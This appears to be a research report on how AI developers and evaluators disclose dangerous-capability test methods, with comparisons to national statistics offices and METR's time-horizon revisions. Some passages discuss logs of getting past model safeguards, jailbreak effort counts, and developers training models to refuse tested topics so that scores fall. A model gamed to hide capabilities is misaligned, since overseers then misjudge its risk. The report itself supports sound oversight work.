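The most serious reason for withholding part of a method is that it could help someone cause harm, which specialists call an information hazard. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons and little-known facts about particular pathogens. A test for such knowledge may need to include it in the questions and answers. In cybersecurity tests, the hazard could be a working method of attack.

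Elicitation records can be hazardous too, because a complete log of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. ISED, the Canadian department, warns evaluators to consider what readers could infer from a report as well as what it states. For example, if a developer published results for each step of making a weapon, an attacker could learn which steps the model helps with most.

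The risk of helping someone build a weapon usually justifies removing some words or numbers, but rarely a whole entry. The number of questions, the grader's error rates and the time staff had to study the results would not help anyone build one. Developers can even publish a dangerous question in redacted form, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study of AI and biological threats.

Developers can also report how much effort went into an attack on their safeguards without describing the attack. In a sample entry by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary developer reports that its staff tried 47 ways to get the model to ignore its safeguards and spent 240 hours developing these and other techniques. Readers can tell from this roughly how hard the staff tried, but someone outside the company has to see the techniques to judge how good they were.

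### Test questions that leak into training data

Published test questions can leak into a later model's training data, a problem that researchers call contamination. The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would answer a share *p* of the others correctly, its score will be

c + (1 − c)p

With *p* at 50% and a fifth of the questions memorised, the model scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, which is ten points higher than it would score on new questions.

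Evaluators can keep part of a test private, as a "held-out" set. ISED recommends this because the private questions give at least one uncontaminated score, and comparing it with the score on the public questions can reveal contamination. Suppose an evaluator splits 400 questions at random, publishes 300 and keeps 100 private. A model gets 72% of the public questions right and 60% of the private ones. The unpaired test from the previous section gives *z* ≈ 2.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the evaluator had kept only 25 questions private, the same percentages would give *z* ≈ 1.3, which is too weak to rule out chance.

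Held-out questions only partly solve the problem, because a developer can use the public questions to generate thousands of similar ones and train on those. The model's scores may then rise on both the public and the held-out questions, shrinking or removing the gap that would have revealed the training. ISED therefore argues that evaluators can substantially reduce contamination only by withholding a large proportion of a test, though evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

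Using a private question can also expose it, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. A held-out set is therefore safest when the evaluator can run the model elsewhere or has a firm agreement with the developer. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a supply of new questions.

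A canary string is a long, unique sequence of characters that an evaluator places in a published test file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the file or a copy. But a canary string cannot stop a developer from training on the file. It also fails when someone translates a question or copies it into a forum post without the string. A model that cannot reproduce the string may still have learned the answers.

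The evaluator can also publish synthetic examples, which are invented questions similar to the real ones. These show readers the format and subject while the real questions stay private. However, readers have to trust the evaluator that the examples are as difficult as the real questions, and a very close imitation could itself be dangerous or be useful as a model for training data. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing at least one real question, redacted if necessary. On a 100-question test, contamination of one question can raise a score by at most one point.

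Contamination is therefore a good reason to keep most of the questions private, but it doesn't justify withholding how many there are, who wrote them or how the evaluator marked the answers.

### Training towards a known test

A developer can also deliberately prepare a model for a test. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. They worry that similar problems could affect safety testing.

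On a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer often has reason to want a low score, since that lets it release the model with fewer restrictions. If it knows which topics the test covers, it could train the model to forget them or refuse to discuss them, which would lower the score without necessarily reducing the danger. McCaslin and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from a model, so a test that doesn't try to recover it could be falsely reassuring.

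Evaluators have reason to withhold the contents of their tests from developers, who could train their models towards them. This risk gives a developer little reason to withhold its own tests from the public, because it already knows what they contain. Rival developers could learn from a published test, but they would benefit from training towards it only if someone also used it to judge their models.

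An outside evaluator can publish the subject, format and scoring rule in advance and keep the questions and some variations secret. Schools do roughly the same with exams. A developer that knows the format can still prepare by practising it. The evaluator can limit this by changing the format from time to time, but its scores then become harder to compare over the years.

### Trade secrets

Elicitation is the part of an evaluation most likely to contain trade secrets. A harness that makes a model perform much better in a test is also valuable in a product, so developers have reason to keep it from competitors. STREAM therefore doesn't ask developers to publish proprietary methods.

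Many of the details missing from reports have no obvious commercial value. A competitor would gain little from knowing how many biologists checked the answers to a test. Some missing details had been published elsewhere, including the expert scores that Reed and colleagues found. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors in its reports without naming them.

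Developers sometimes publish even valuable details about a method when they think explaining it is worth more than keeping it secret. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI explained the harness settings behind its higher ARC-AGI-3 score. That benchmark consists of puzzle games, though, which are a much less sensitive subject than biological weapons.

A company can redact real trade secrets and publish the rest. Staufer and colleagues cite the example of companies going public, which may redact proprietary information in their filings. Trade secrecy is also a weaker reason to withhold information from an outsider who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already share sensitive information on such terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories.

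### Cost, deadlines and room to change course

Developers write their reports while preparing to launch a model, often with several teams working at once. McCaslin and colleagues think this pressure makes mistakes more likely. Outside evaluators also face time pressure, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that writing fuller reports could leave less time for the evaluation itself, especially in small organisations.

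The extra work should be modest if the team has kept good records. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for all their criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. They also provide a three-page template and let developers describe their threat model once, then refer back to it for every test. They hope the template will save time overall but have not shown that it does. A small organisation with a low-risk system could reasonably publish less, since ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's possible impact.

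A deadline can explain why a detail was missing on launch day, but it is a poor excuse if the detail is still missing three months later or from the developer's next four reports.

Developers may also be reluctant to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that some prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which makes it hard to set a rule in advance. At the time of their study, Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how the combined results would raise or lower its assessment of risk. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues propose that developers publish a set of results that would worry them, and stay free to revise it as they learn more. A developer would lose some flexibility, because it would have to explain itself if it got those results and released the model anyway, but that explanation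 is much of the benefit for readers.

### Who should receive which details

Different information needs to be kept from different people. A method for getting past a model's safeguards is dangerous to publish, but the developer needs it to fix the problem. Held-out questions should be kept from the developer, though a public institute can safely have them.

Tiered disclosure gives each audience a different amount of detail. ISED describes three audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the results, but not enough to help anyone misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments, official evaluation networks and independent oversight organisations, can receive more sensitive information after careful vetting, if they need it for a legitimate purpose. The developer may need detailed findings, including weaknesses, to improve the model.

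Suppose an outside evaluator, and not the developer, had run the laboratory troubleshooting test. It could divide the information like this:

| Information | Public | Trusted body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, number of questions, scoring rule, grader's error rates | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Questions and answers | One redacted question; how the evaluator wrote and checked the set | The full set | Only questions the evaluator no longer plans to use |
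| Prompts and harness | Summary, limits and amount of effort | Full prompts and code | Full prompts and code, without clues to the held-out questions |
| Ways around the safeguards | Number tried, hours spent and how often they worked, if this is safe to publish | Working methods, if needed to improve safety | Working methods, so that staff can fix the weaknesses |
| Results | Scores with intervals; a pass or fail for each numbered question | Full logs | Detailed findings and examples of failures |

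If the developer runs the test itself, it already has everything in the last column and mainly has to decide what to give the other two audiences. Nobody is then there to stop it from training on its own private questions. ISED suggests that impartial outside organisations, including the government institutes in the international evaluation network, should hold some test questions. Canada belongs to that network, so ISED is recommending a role for its own partners, but few other bodies are both secure and independent enough to hold the questions.

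Tiered systems also have drawbacks. Each additional copy of a dangerous question is another that someone could steal. Researchers outside the trusted group cannot check the hidden details, though they may be the most likely to spot a mistake. The public has to rely on the trusted body's judgment, and a basic tiered system does not require that body to say anything publicly.

### A statement from someone who has seen the omitted details

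STREAM fills this gap by asking the developer to give the omitted detail to a trusted independent body and publish that body's statement. If the report also confirms that the body received that specific detail, STREAM gives the developer the same credit as if it had published the detail.

Reed and colleagues would have an outside reviewer check that the testers followed good elicitation practice and confirm this publicly. They give developers no credit for merely claiming that a detail was too sensitive to publish.

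How useful the statement is depends on what it covers. "We have reviewed the omitted material" confirms only that the material exists. A better statement on the troubleshooting test might read as follows:

> We read all 100 questions and all 14 versions of the prompt, but did not rerun the test. The published sample question is of average difficulty. The omitted questions contain information that could help someone work with dangerous pathogens. The omitted prompts contain no such information, but they do contain commercially valuable methods. The report describes both accurately.

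A reader learns from this that there are two separate reasons for secrecy, that nobody outside the company has repeated the result, and that the sample question is not unusually easy. The reader could not otherwise check that last point.

Such a statement has some precedent. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR has read an unredacted version of a developer's safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

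STREAM asks for a statement "relevant to" the omitted information but doesn't specify how much it must cover, so a vague one might be enough. The developer also gets the same credit for withholding a detail with a statement as for publishing it, so the scoring system gives it no reason to publish in doubtful cases. A stricter rule could give credit only if the outsider agrees that the omission was necessary. That would take more of the outsider's time, usually in the busy weeks before a launch, and an outsider that depends on the developer for future access might hesitate to object.

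### Telling a justified omission from a convenient one

Brundage and colleagues believe that legitimate reasons "far from fully" explain what is missing from public reports. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI systems and would benefit from more demand for outside scrutiny. Evidence from individual reports at least partly supports their view, because some of the missing details were harmless, easy to include or already public.

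Developers also have reason to withhold results that look bad, though they are unlikely to say so. Brundage and colleagues note that reports of safety problems can lead to hostile press coverage, which may tempt developers to obscure the problems. McCaslin and colleagues cite a worse case from the drug industry, where Merck concealed worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

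An outsider who sees only the public report can still check whether the developer's stated reason for withholding a detail fits that detail. A risk of misuse can explain why a developer withholds a test question, but not why it omits a confidence interval. The outsider can also compare the report with what others have published about the same test and with the developer's own earlier reports. Staufer and colleagues gave four Google DeepMind documents scores between 0.56 and 1.44, so the company was able to disclose more than it did in the lowest-scoring one. However, the documents covered different models, and some of the variation could reflect differences in risk or purpose.

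The developer can make these checks easier by noting each omission. For example, someone can verify the statement "We withheld the 14 prompts because they contain proprietary methods; the institute has a copy." If the report doesn't mention prompts, a reader without a checklist such as STREAM may not notice they are missing. A developer could also give a date for reviewing each omission, since commercial secrets lose value as models age, although instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous.

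The problem is harder when a developer leaves out entire results. Suppose it runs 12 tests and publishes eight. If it chose which four to omit without regard to their results, the chance of omitting exactly the four most worrying ones would be 1 in 495. Checking whether those four were omitted requires all 12 results, so it can be done by someone with access to the developer's records but not by an outsider who has only the report.

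Even then, the pattern would not prove that the developer was hiding bad news. The tests with the most worrying results may also contain the most dangerous material, so an honest developer might withhold more about them. But the danger is usually in the questions and answers, and the developer can nearly always publish the score without them. If it withholds the score too, it should have to show an independent reviewer how the score could help an attacker.

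## How do national statistics offices open and align their methods?

National statistics offices also have to publish figures without releasing all the records behind them. An unemployment rate, for example, comes from interviews with people who were promised confidentiality, so outsiders can't simply repeat the calculation. Over several decades, the offices have developed common rules for describing their methods, revising old figures and reviewing one another. These rules have worked well in some ways and failed badly in others.

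The most general rules are ten principles from the United Nations. The UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* traces them to a 1991 text by European statisticians, which the UN's Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Under the principles, statistics offices should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and publish information about their sources, methods and procedures. They should also use international concepts and classifications, and may comment publicly when someone misuses their figures. Records about individual people and businesses must stay confidential, so an office has to explain how it calculated average pay without revealing what any one person earned.

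The UN's ten principles of official statistics contain no penalties. CARICOM's *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* includes a handbook text on how countries can comply. For instance, it recommends that the law list the grounds for removing a chief statistician and exclude any that would compromise professional independence.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, has more specific requirements. It created its Special Data Dissemination Standard in 1996, after a financial crisis in Mexico. Countries join voluntarily, but members must publish certain economic data at set intervals and by set deadlines. They also publish a release calendar, describe their methods, disclose which officials see figures before release, and give advance notice of major changes in method. A separate IMF framework for assessing data quality covers the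 legal and institutional setting, integrity, sound methods, accuracy, usefulness (including timeliness and revisions) and accessibility.

### Common definitions and file formats

Countries can compare unemployment rates only if they agree on who counts as unemployed. The usual international definition covers people who have no work, are available for work and have recently looked for it, so it excludes people who want a job but have stopped looking. International manuals set out such definitions, and national offices publish handbooks that explain how they apply them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, has a *Handbook of Methods* that describes the sample, questions and calculations for each of its surveys.

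Offices also share a file format called SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), which seven international organisations began developing in 2001. An SDMX file labels each number with codes for details such as country, unit and seasonal adjustment. Another code gives the number's status, such as "P" for provisional, "E" for estimated or "B" for a break in series. A researcher combining data from 30 countries can use a short program to find every marked break instead of reading 30 sets of notes.

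European offices use a related structure for their quality reports, with the same headings in each, including sampling error, non-response, revisions and the period over which figures are comparable. Two countries' figures may still not be comparable, but readers can use the reports to find out why.

### How a monthly jobs figure changes

The US payroll employment estimate, for example, is revised on a published schedule. Every month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 121,000 employers, with some 631,000 worksites, to find out how many people are on their payrolls. Employers have three months to answer. Horrigan (2026) explains in *How Can We Improve Trust in Federal Economic Statistics?* that about 60% reply in time for the first estimate, 90–92% for the second and 95% for the third.

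The bureau also updates its seasonal adjustment each month. The adjustment removes regular patterns, such as shops hiring extra staff before Christmas, so that readers can see the underlying trend. Each update can change old figures even if no employer sends in a late answer.

Once a year, the bureau compares the survey with a nearly complete count of jobs, which comes mainly from the tax records employers file for unemployment insurance, and corrects the survey's figures to match. This correction is called a benchmark. The count is more accurate than the survey, but it arrives months later, when it is much less useful for setting interest rates.

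Revisions can look alarming even when the survey is working normally. In its report for July 2025, the bureau cut its figure for job growth in May from 144,000 to 19,000 and its figure for June from 147,000 to 14,000, removing around 90% of the growth it had reported for those months. But monthly growth is a small difference between two very large totals. US payrolls contain roughly 160 million jobs, and the June revision was less than 0.1% of that total.

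A simplified calculation shows how little the late replies had to differ from the early ones. Suppose the first June estimate used 60% of employers and the second used 91%, that early and late employers were of similar size, and that the seasonal adjustment stayed the same. Growth of 147,000 jobs is about 0.092% of 160 million, and growth of 14,000 is about 0.009%. If *x* is the growth among employers that replied late, then

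(0.60 × 0.092% + 0.31*x*) / 0.91 = 0.009%

which gives *x* ≈ −0.15%. Early employers would have added about 9 jobs for every 10,000, and late ones would have cut about 15. The real revision also included changes in the seasonal adjustment, so the actual difference between the two groups may have been larger or smaller.

Because the schedule is public, a revision is not in itself a sign of error or manipulation, but a large one still needs an explanation. Michael Horrigan, president of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organisation, suggests asking whether revisions are growing over time, whether a few industries account for them, and how much comes from late replies rather than seasonal adjustment. An unusually large revision can also be an early sign that the economy is changing direction.

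The offices also announce release dates in advance, which makes it harder for politicians to release figures when it suits them. Before this was standard practice, President Eisenhower announced favourable unemployment figures ahead of the November elections in 1954, 1956 and 1958, according to Horrigan.

Changes to the method itself usually take longer. The bureau spent several years checking private data on new-car prices before using them in its consumer price index. The economist John Haltiwanger, in an interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, argues that US agencies should move from surveys towards digital records, but that they would need to run both systems for a time to keep their figures comparable. Running both costs money that many of the agencies don't have. Eight of the 13 main US statistical agencies have lost at least 16% of their purchasing power since 2009, according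 to an American Statistical Association report that Horrigan cites.

### Who reviews the statistics offices

European statistics offices review one another against the European Statistics Code of Practice. The code dates from 2005 and now has 16 principles, on matters such as independence, methodology and equal access to new figures. The European Commission's *Final report on the third round* (2024) describes 32 reviews from 2021 to 2023.

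Eight teams of four reviewed the national offices. Their members came from national statistics offices, outside bodies and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and nobody reviewed their own country's office. ESGAB, an independent European board that advises on how offices apply the code, handled the review of Eurostat so that Eurostat would not oversee its own.

Each office first filled in a questionnaire and supplied evidence for its answers. The team then visited to question staff and meet people who use the statistics, including journalists, researchers and businesses. In France, the visit lasted five days and covered the national office (INSEE) and three statistical offices inside ministries, according to CASD's *The report of the 3rd Peer Review for the PSS is published*.

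The team decided what to recommend. If the office disagreed with a recommendation, it could say so in the report and take no further action on it. The office and Eurostat both published the report, then a plan that set a deadline and named a responsible institution for each improvement. Eurostat checks progress every year until the end of 2027.

The teams made 581 recommendations to 31 countries. Of these, 68 addressed parts of the code that a country was doing little or nothing to follow, and the other 513 suggested improvements to existing practice.

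| Principle | All recommendations | Needed to comply with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Professional independence | 68 | 21 |
| Coordination and cooperation | 80 | 16 |
| Impartiality and objectivity | 40 | 12 |
| Sound methodology | 45 | 0 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 5 | 0 |
| The other 11 principles | 343 | 19 |

Nearly three-quarters of the serious findings were about independence, coordination and impartiality. Many of the recommendations on impartiality were for offices to stop giving selected people early access to new figures, or at least to restrict it and explain the reason.

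The peer review teams did not evaluate individual statistics, because EU law provides other checks for those. The zeros for methodology and accuracy therefore do not show that a country's published figures are correct.

Reviewers also recommended changes that the offices had no power to make, such as stronger protection for a chief statistician, which often requires a new law. After the second round, several improvements stalled because nobody had involved or informed the authorities responsible for them, so in the third round the offices tried to involve those authorities earlier.

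The number of recommendations is a poor guide to whether offices are improving, because the third round covered the whole code and more organisations than before. The Commission's reports also differ on the scope of the second round. European Commission (2016) reported that it covered all 15 principles then in force, while the 2024 report describes it as focusing mainly on a subset.

### How researchers get access to confidential records

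Many statistics offices run secure research environments where outsiders can check the original records, which published methods and peer reviews don't let them do. The OECD's *National statistical offices as emerging trusted intermediaries in data governance* studied 16 offices and found that many now help government bodies, researchers and sometimes companies share data.

A common way to manage this access is the "Five Safes", which staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether businesses that reply late to a payroll survey are more likely to be cutting jobs. The office would consider five things:

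- Safe projects: whether the study has a legitimate purpose and really needs confidential data.
- Safe people: whether the researcher has the right training and has accepted rules about confidentiality.
- Safe settings: whether she will work on a secure system that prevents her from copying the records.
- Safe data: whether staff have removed names and other details that she doesn't need.
- Safe outputs: whether her results could reveal anything about one person or business.

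The last check is difficult because two tables that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret together. If one table shows 940 jobs at a town's 12 food factories and another shows 310 jobs at the 11 smallest, a reader can subtract to find that the largest employs 630 people, even though neither table names a factory. Staff therefore have to compare new results with what others have already published.

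The five controls support one another. An office can leave more detail in the records if the researcher works in a locked-down system, but would have to remove much more before letting her take a copy home. The results can be open to everyone even when the records stay restricted, and Horrigan credits academic access to confidential US data with providing more independent checks on official figures.

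### Greece, Argentina and the United States

None of this prevented Greece from reporting badly wrong deficit figures. In spring 2009, its government told the European Commission to expect a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for that year. In October, after an election, a new government raised the figure to 12.5%. Eurostat reported 13.6% in April 2010 and 15.4% in November. Part of the increase came from the recession, which had made the spring forecast outdated, but the October figures also raised the deficit for 2008, which had already ended, from 5.0% to 7.7%.

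Eurostat had publicly questioned Greek figures several times in the years before the 2009 crisis. It could ask for explanations, but EU governments gave it stronger powers to inspect a country's public accounts only in July 2010. European statistics offices had completed their first round of peer reviews in 2008. Those reviews examined how offices followed parts of the code, and checking deficits was a separate task.

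Andreas Georgiou, who took charge of Greece's reformed statistics office in August 2010, corrected the country's deficit figure to 15.4%. Eurostat accepted the figure without reservations, but Greek prosecutors pursued him for years over claims that he had inflated it. In 2017, a court convicted him of breach of duty because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. He later joined ESGAB.

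Argentina's government began interfering with the official price index in 2007. For several years, official inflation was around 10%, while many private economists estimated it at above 20%. The government fined some of those economists for publishing their estimates. In February 2013, the IMF censured Argentina for failing to correct its inflation and GDP figures, the first time it had taken this step against a member. It lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index.

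Greece and Argentina had both subscribed to the IMF's data standard, which includes published descriptions of methods. Those descriptions were of little use if the statistics office did not follow them or if someone supplied false inputs. Figures from other sources were more useful. Economists were also collecting prices themselves, which made Argentina's official inflation rate hard to believe.

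The American case is different because the figures appear to have been sound. On 1 August 2025, the day the bureau published the May and June revisions, President Trump dismissed its head, Erika McEntarfer. The administration claimed that she had manipulated the data for political reasons and that the June revision was the largest since 1968. Horrigan found that it was the 23rd largest since 1979. It was the sixth largest since 2003, when the bureau began choosing its sample of employers at random. He considers the revisions large but fully explainable.

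Horrigan could check the claim because the bureau had published its earlier estimates, its revisions and the share of employers that replied on time. This openness made it possible to refute the accusation, but it didn't prevent McEntarfer's dismissal and may not have done much for public confidence. In surveys that Horrigan cites, the share of Americans who agreed that federal statistics are generally accurate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 32% in September. The dismissal came between those dates, though the surveys can't show that it caused the fall.

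Explaining the revisions more clearly might have helped the bureau. Until January 2023, its monthly report included a statement in which the commissioner could discuss unusual movements in the data. Horrigan calls the lack of such an explanation in 2025 a missed opportunity. He also criticises the administration for disbanding the expert committees that advised the statistical agencies. The Committee on National Statistics, an independent body within the US National Academies, still reviews the agencies' work.

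### Which of these practices would suit AI developers?

Statisticians and AI specialists already borrow from each other, but mostly for purposes other than test reporting. *Innovation and regulatory evolution*, from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, expects official statisticians who use AI to follow the same code as for any other method. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes adding measures of AI use to official economic statistics. Using the statistics offices' system as a model for how AI developers report their own tests is a looser comparison, with important differences.

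Statistics offices generally have a legal duty to publish figures, including embarrassing ones, whereas AI developers can usually choose whether to publish. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that public information about how far companies have automated their own research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. Developers also can't easily copy a monthly release calendar, because a launch date may be a commercial secret. But a developer could publish a list of tests in advance and promise to report every result within, say, 30 days of each launch, so that readers would notice if a test was missing.

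Scheduled revisions would also be useful, although AI testing has no equivalent of the annual count of jobs, because nobody has a complete record of what a model can do. The closest substitute is a later test with better elicitation, which will more often raise a capability estimate than lower it, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

A developer could publish a first estimate at launch and a revised one three months later, using what outside evaluators had learned since. If its last five revisions had each raised the score by 4 to 12 points, a reader would know that a first score of 62% might well end up between 66% and 74%, which matters a lot if the threshold of concern is 70%. The developer would need to allow for such revisions before launch, because discovering late that a model is dangerous does far more harm than correcting a jobs figure late.

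Of the statistics offices' practices, common definitions would probably be the easiest for AI developers to adopt, because developers can share them without sharing records. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic based this figure on a rating scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, and believes other developers could produce the same measure from their own data with outside validation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power.

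A common definition needs a common unit as well as a common scale. If a company's AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, but mostly short ones that make up 10% of the working hours, the company could report either 26% or 10%. A competitor that divides its work into larger tasks might get another figure. Statistics offices deal with this by agreeing on both the unit and the categories. Developers would need similar rules for what counts as a task, an attempt or an incident.

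Peer review is harder to transfer to AI companies. European statistics offices don't compete for customers, and a French statistician can read Spain's internal procedures without harming Spain. A reviewer from a rival AI company might learn secrets or have a reason to be harsh. Because there are only a few large developers, they might also go easy on one another, since each expects the other to review it later. A team drawn mainly from government institutes and independent evaluators would avoid most of these problems. It could perhaps include one specialist from another developer, who would see only the less sensitive material.

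Outside reviewers have less control over what they publish about an AI company than the European teams have over their reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't judge that evidence themselves.

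The Five Safes fit AI testing better than full publication does. Statistics offices can usually publish their methods and keep only the records confidential, but the questions and prompts in a test for biological risk may themselves be dangerous. A qualified researcher could study them on a secure system and take away only checked results. The output check would have to catch clues to dangerous knowledge or unpublished questions, as well as personal information. It would also need people who understand both biology and AI, and there aren't many of them.

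Training towards a test is a smaller problem for statistics offices than for AI evaluators. Employers have little reason to hire people just to influence a payroll survey, and the office keeps the names of the sampled businesses confidential. The office can also ask employers the same question for decades, while an AI evaluator has to keep replacing questions that have leaked. Each replacement can make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones, so evaluators would need to test some models on both the old and new questions.

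Independence would be the hardest thing to copy because a developer's testing team, unlike the Bureau of Labor Statistics, works for an organization that sells what the team measures. The developer could let the head of testing choose the methods and publish the results without approval from the product or sales teams, and promise not to dismiss that person over an unwelcome result. These commitments would be useful, but the company's leaders could withdraw them. Even among European statistics offices, where independence is usually written into law, more of the serious findings concerned independence than any other principle.

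## How should changes in an evaluation method be recorded?

Statistics offices announce a change of method in advance and mark the break in their data. AI evaluators have to change their tests much more often, because the tests become too easy for newer models, questions leak, and people find mistakes in them. If a score rises from 50% to 60% between two reports, a reader needs to know whether the model improved or the test changed.

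A change log is a dated public list of such changes. For each one, it should give the version and date, what changed and why, which published results are affected and by how much, and whether the evaluator reran older models. It should also state the kind of change, because that determines what readers can do with the old figures:

- Error correction: the evaluator miscalculated what it meant to measure. The new figure replaces the old one, and the team can often compute it from stored results.
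- Change of tasks: old and new scores come from different questions, so the evaluator has to run some older models on the new ones.
- Change of harness: the questions are the same but the software around the model is different. The evaluator should run the same models on the same questions with both versions.
- Change of definition: the evaluator decides to count something else, for example by leaving out attempts in which a model cheated instead of counting them as failures. The new figure doesn't correct the old one, so an evaluator that changes such a rule should publish both for a while.

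### New tasks and a new harness at METR

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the first version of the task set behind its time-horizon estimates with Time Horizon 1.1. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR revised its estimate of how long a person needs for 26 of the changed tasks. Because METR expresses time horizons in human working time, these revisions can change a model's horizon even if the model passes and fails the same tasks as before.

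METR also switched from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which UK AISI developed. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Four of them also have a published result on the new tasks (all figures are in minutes):

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |
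| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6 | 5 |

The new software multiplied Claude Opus 4.5's result by 0.93 and the new tasks multiplied it by 1.19, for a combined factor of 1.11. METR concluded that the software explained a fairly small share of the changes overall. o3 did significantly better with the old software on the old tasks, but on the new tasks its result was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

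METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR ran two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them. Evaluators who expect to change a test should likewise run models on the new version before those models are withdrawn.

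### A mistake in the curve

Five weeks later, METR corrected an error in its calculations. It estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The calculation also included a penalty for large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the set, so its curve reaches 50% only near the longest ones. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty overstated the horizons of the strongest models.

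On 3 March, METR put one line about this in the update list on its results page, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The line doesn't give the size of the error or the models affected. A long post by METR (2026) on 20 March supplied both, along with a comparison for every model. A complete log entry could have fitted that information into a few lines:

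| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Time Horizon 1.1, calculation corrected on 3 March 2026 |
| Kind of change | Error correction; same tasks, harness and definition |
| What changed and why | Removed the effect of a penalty that had mistakenly made the curves too shallow |
| Results affected | 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, with smaller changes for earlier models. 80% horizons generally rose. |
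| Older models | Recalculated from existing results; no new runs |

The 20% error is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, which METR says is often a factor of two in either direction. But it shifted the estimates for all the strongest models the same way, so it also affected the apparent rate of progress.

The post also describes debatable choices that are not mistakes, such as which curve to fit to a model's results. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve much steeper. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A curve with the same steepness for every model predicted unseen results best. If METR adopts it, the log should record a change of method rather than another error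 correction, since the earlier figures were defensible.

METR's update list also has gaps. In August 2026 it had no entry for the January change of tasks, though the page let readers switch between the two versions and linked to the announcement, code and data. An answer further down the page still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is roughly its result on the old tasks. Its result on the new tasks was 3 hours 34 minutes. The page described six attempts at each task, but eight was typical according to the March post. The number of attempts may ordinarily vary between models, but a reader can't tell from the list.

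### How to link two versions of a test

An evaluator can sometimes convert old scores to the scale of a new test. It runs both versions on the same models, divides each new score by the old one, and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. For *k* models, the conversion factor is

L = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)^(1/k)

where each *r* is one model's new score divided by its old one. The geometric mean suits ratios because a doubling and a halving cancel out. With an ordinary average, ratios of 2 and 0.5 would give 1.25.

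Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 289 minutes on the old tasks to 320 on the new ones, a ratio of 1.11. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on the old tasks, and METR's January announcement gave no result for it on the new ones. Converting Sonnet 4.5's result using only the Opus 4.5 ratio would give 122 × 1.11, or about 135 minutes.

One model is a weak basis for a conversion. METR's list of old and new estimates has both figures for seven models:

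| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |

The five newer models give a conversion factor of 1.23, which raises Sonnet 4.5's 122 minutes to about 150. Adding the two versions of GPT-4 reduces the factor to 0.96, which lowers the 122 minutes to 117.

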